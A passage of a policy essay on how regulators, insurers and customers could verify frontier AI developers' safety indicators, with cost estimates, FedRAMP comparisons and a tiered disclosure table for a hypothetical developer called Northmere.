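But lawmakers could easily choose the wrong measures and then take years to change them. King, of the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, favours the FRONTIER Act partly because it leaves detailed technical standards out of the statute. A regulator could define the indicators instead and revise them every year, as FedRAMP does.

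Fines must also be large enough to matter. A single $1 million fine is at most 0.2 per cent of yearly revenue for a company above California's threshold. The FRONTIER Act would count each day as a separate violation, so a 100-day violation could cost $100 million.

### Insurers and private customers

A voluntary scheme could start soonest. Banks and hospitals could refuse to buy from developers that don't publish indicators, much as many companies now insist on a SOC 2 report. Insurers could offer lower premiums to developers with good results, and would have their own money at stake if those results were false. A similar arrangement has worked for steam boilers, which American insurers have inspected since the 1860s.

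AI catastrophes are too rare for insurers to learn which precautions work, as they did with boiler explosions, and an insurer's losses stop at the policy limit. Suppose Northmere has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of causing $50 billion in damage, and its policy pays at most $500 million. The expected damage is $50 million a year, but the insurer expects to pay only $500,000. A safeguard that halved the risk would reduce the expected damage by $25 million a year but save the insurer only $250,000, so the insurer would discount the annual premium by no more than $250,000.

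Insurance therefore suits smaller and more frequent harms, such as an AI agent deleting a customer's files. Private customers also overlook some risks, because a bank cares whether the model it uses leaks its data but has little reason to ask about a model that Northmere hasn't released.

For catastrophic risks, a legal duty is the strongest of these options because a developer can't escape it by giving up a customer or a policy. Government contracts would be a good place to try the indicators first, since agencies could drop a useless indicator without changing the law.

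### Whether anyone can read it

Whoever receives the evidence must be able to understand it, a problem FedRAMP has already met. Providers argued that producing machine-readable data was pointless while agencies couldn't use it. According to Elevate, FedRAMP replied that agencies couldn't justify buying the tools while the data didn't exist, and gave the example of the Defense Department's chief information office, which was buying tools but had no industry data to put in them. Requiring the data first is sensible, but FedRAMP's advisory committee was still worried about agencies' tools in July.

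A regulator could manage the amount of data AI developers would send. If ten developers each reported eight indicators once a day, it would receive 29,200 results a year. If 2 per cent of these were failures and each took three hours to follow up, the work would occupy about one full-time analyst. New York already plans to charge large developers for the cost of running its scheme, so it could presumably pay for one.

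Finding the right analyst would be harder. Staff at an emergency management office may not know whether changing the model that grades a deception test makes the test worthless. The regulator would need a few people skilled enough to work at the developers, or a contract with outside experts who don't also work for those companies.

Several regulators may want the same evidence. California and New York can each accept an incident report made under an equivalent federal rule. If states also agreed on one data format, a developer could send the same file to all of them, and a small state could use the larger states' software.

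### Keeping the feed secret without hiding failures

A live feed of failed safeguards would be useful to an attacker. If Northmere reported that its overnight route had no classifier, anyone who read the report before the gap was fixed would know where to send dangerous requests. Each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. If ten offices hold the data and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of a breach in a given year, the chance of at least one breach is about 18 per cent.

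The numbers can also reveal trade secrets. Competitors could tell from a daily count of servers and training runs how fast Northmere was growing and perhaps when it was about to release a model. But withholding the counts would make it easier for Northmere to leave systems out of the evidence unnoticed.

The usual solution is to give some readers more detail than others. FedRAMP already gives basic facts to the public and detailed evidence to agencies. State laws exempt incident reports from public records requests, and the public will see only anonymised summaries, from 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. Because there are so few large developers, an anonymised summary may reveal which company it describes or be too vague to be useful.

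Northmere could use an arrangement like this one, which is only an illustration:

| Reader | Evidence | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Definitions, passes and failures, assessor's name | Monthly; failures after repair or 30 days, whichever comes first |
| Affected customers | Failures in services they use, and what to do | Within three days, in confidence |
| Regulator | Counts, exclusions, every failure and the planned repair | Within one day |
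| Assessor | Code and raw records | At any time, on Northmere's premises |

Without the 30-day limit, Northmere could keep a failure secret by never repairing it. The public notice could say that a safeguard had failed without naming the route. The regulator should also get the exact location of a weakness only when it needs it, since knowing that one customer route lacks a classifier is usually enough for it to ask about the repair.

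A developer could still label an embarrassing result a trade secret. California and New York require it to describe and justify its redactions and to keep the full text for five years, but they do not require it to send that text to anyone. The FRONTIER Act would give the Under Secretary unredacted copies of developers' release reports. It would also let federal and state officials challenge redactions in verifiers' reports as excessive, and the Under Secretary would have 30 days to rule on each challenge.
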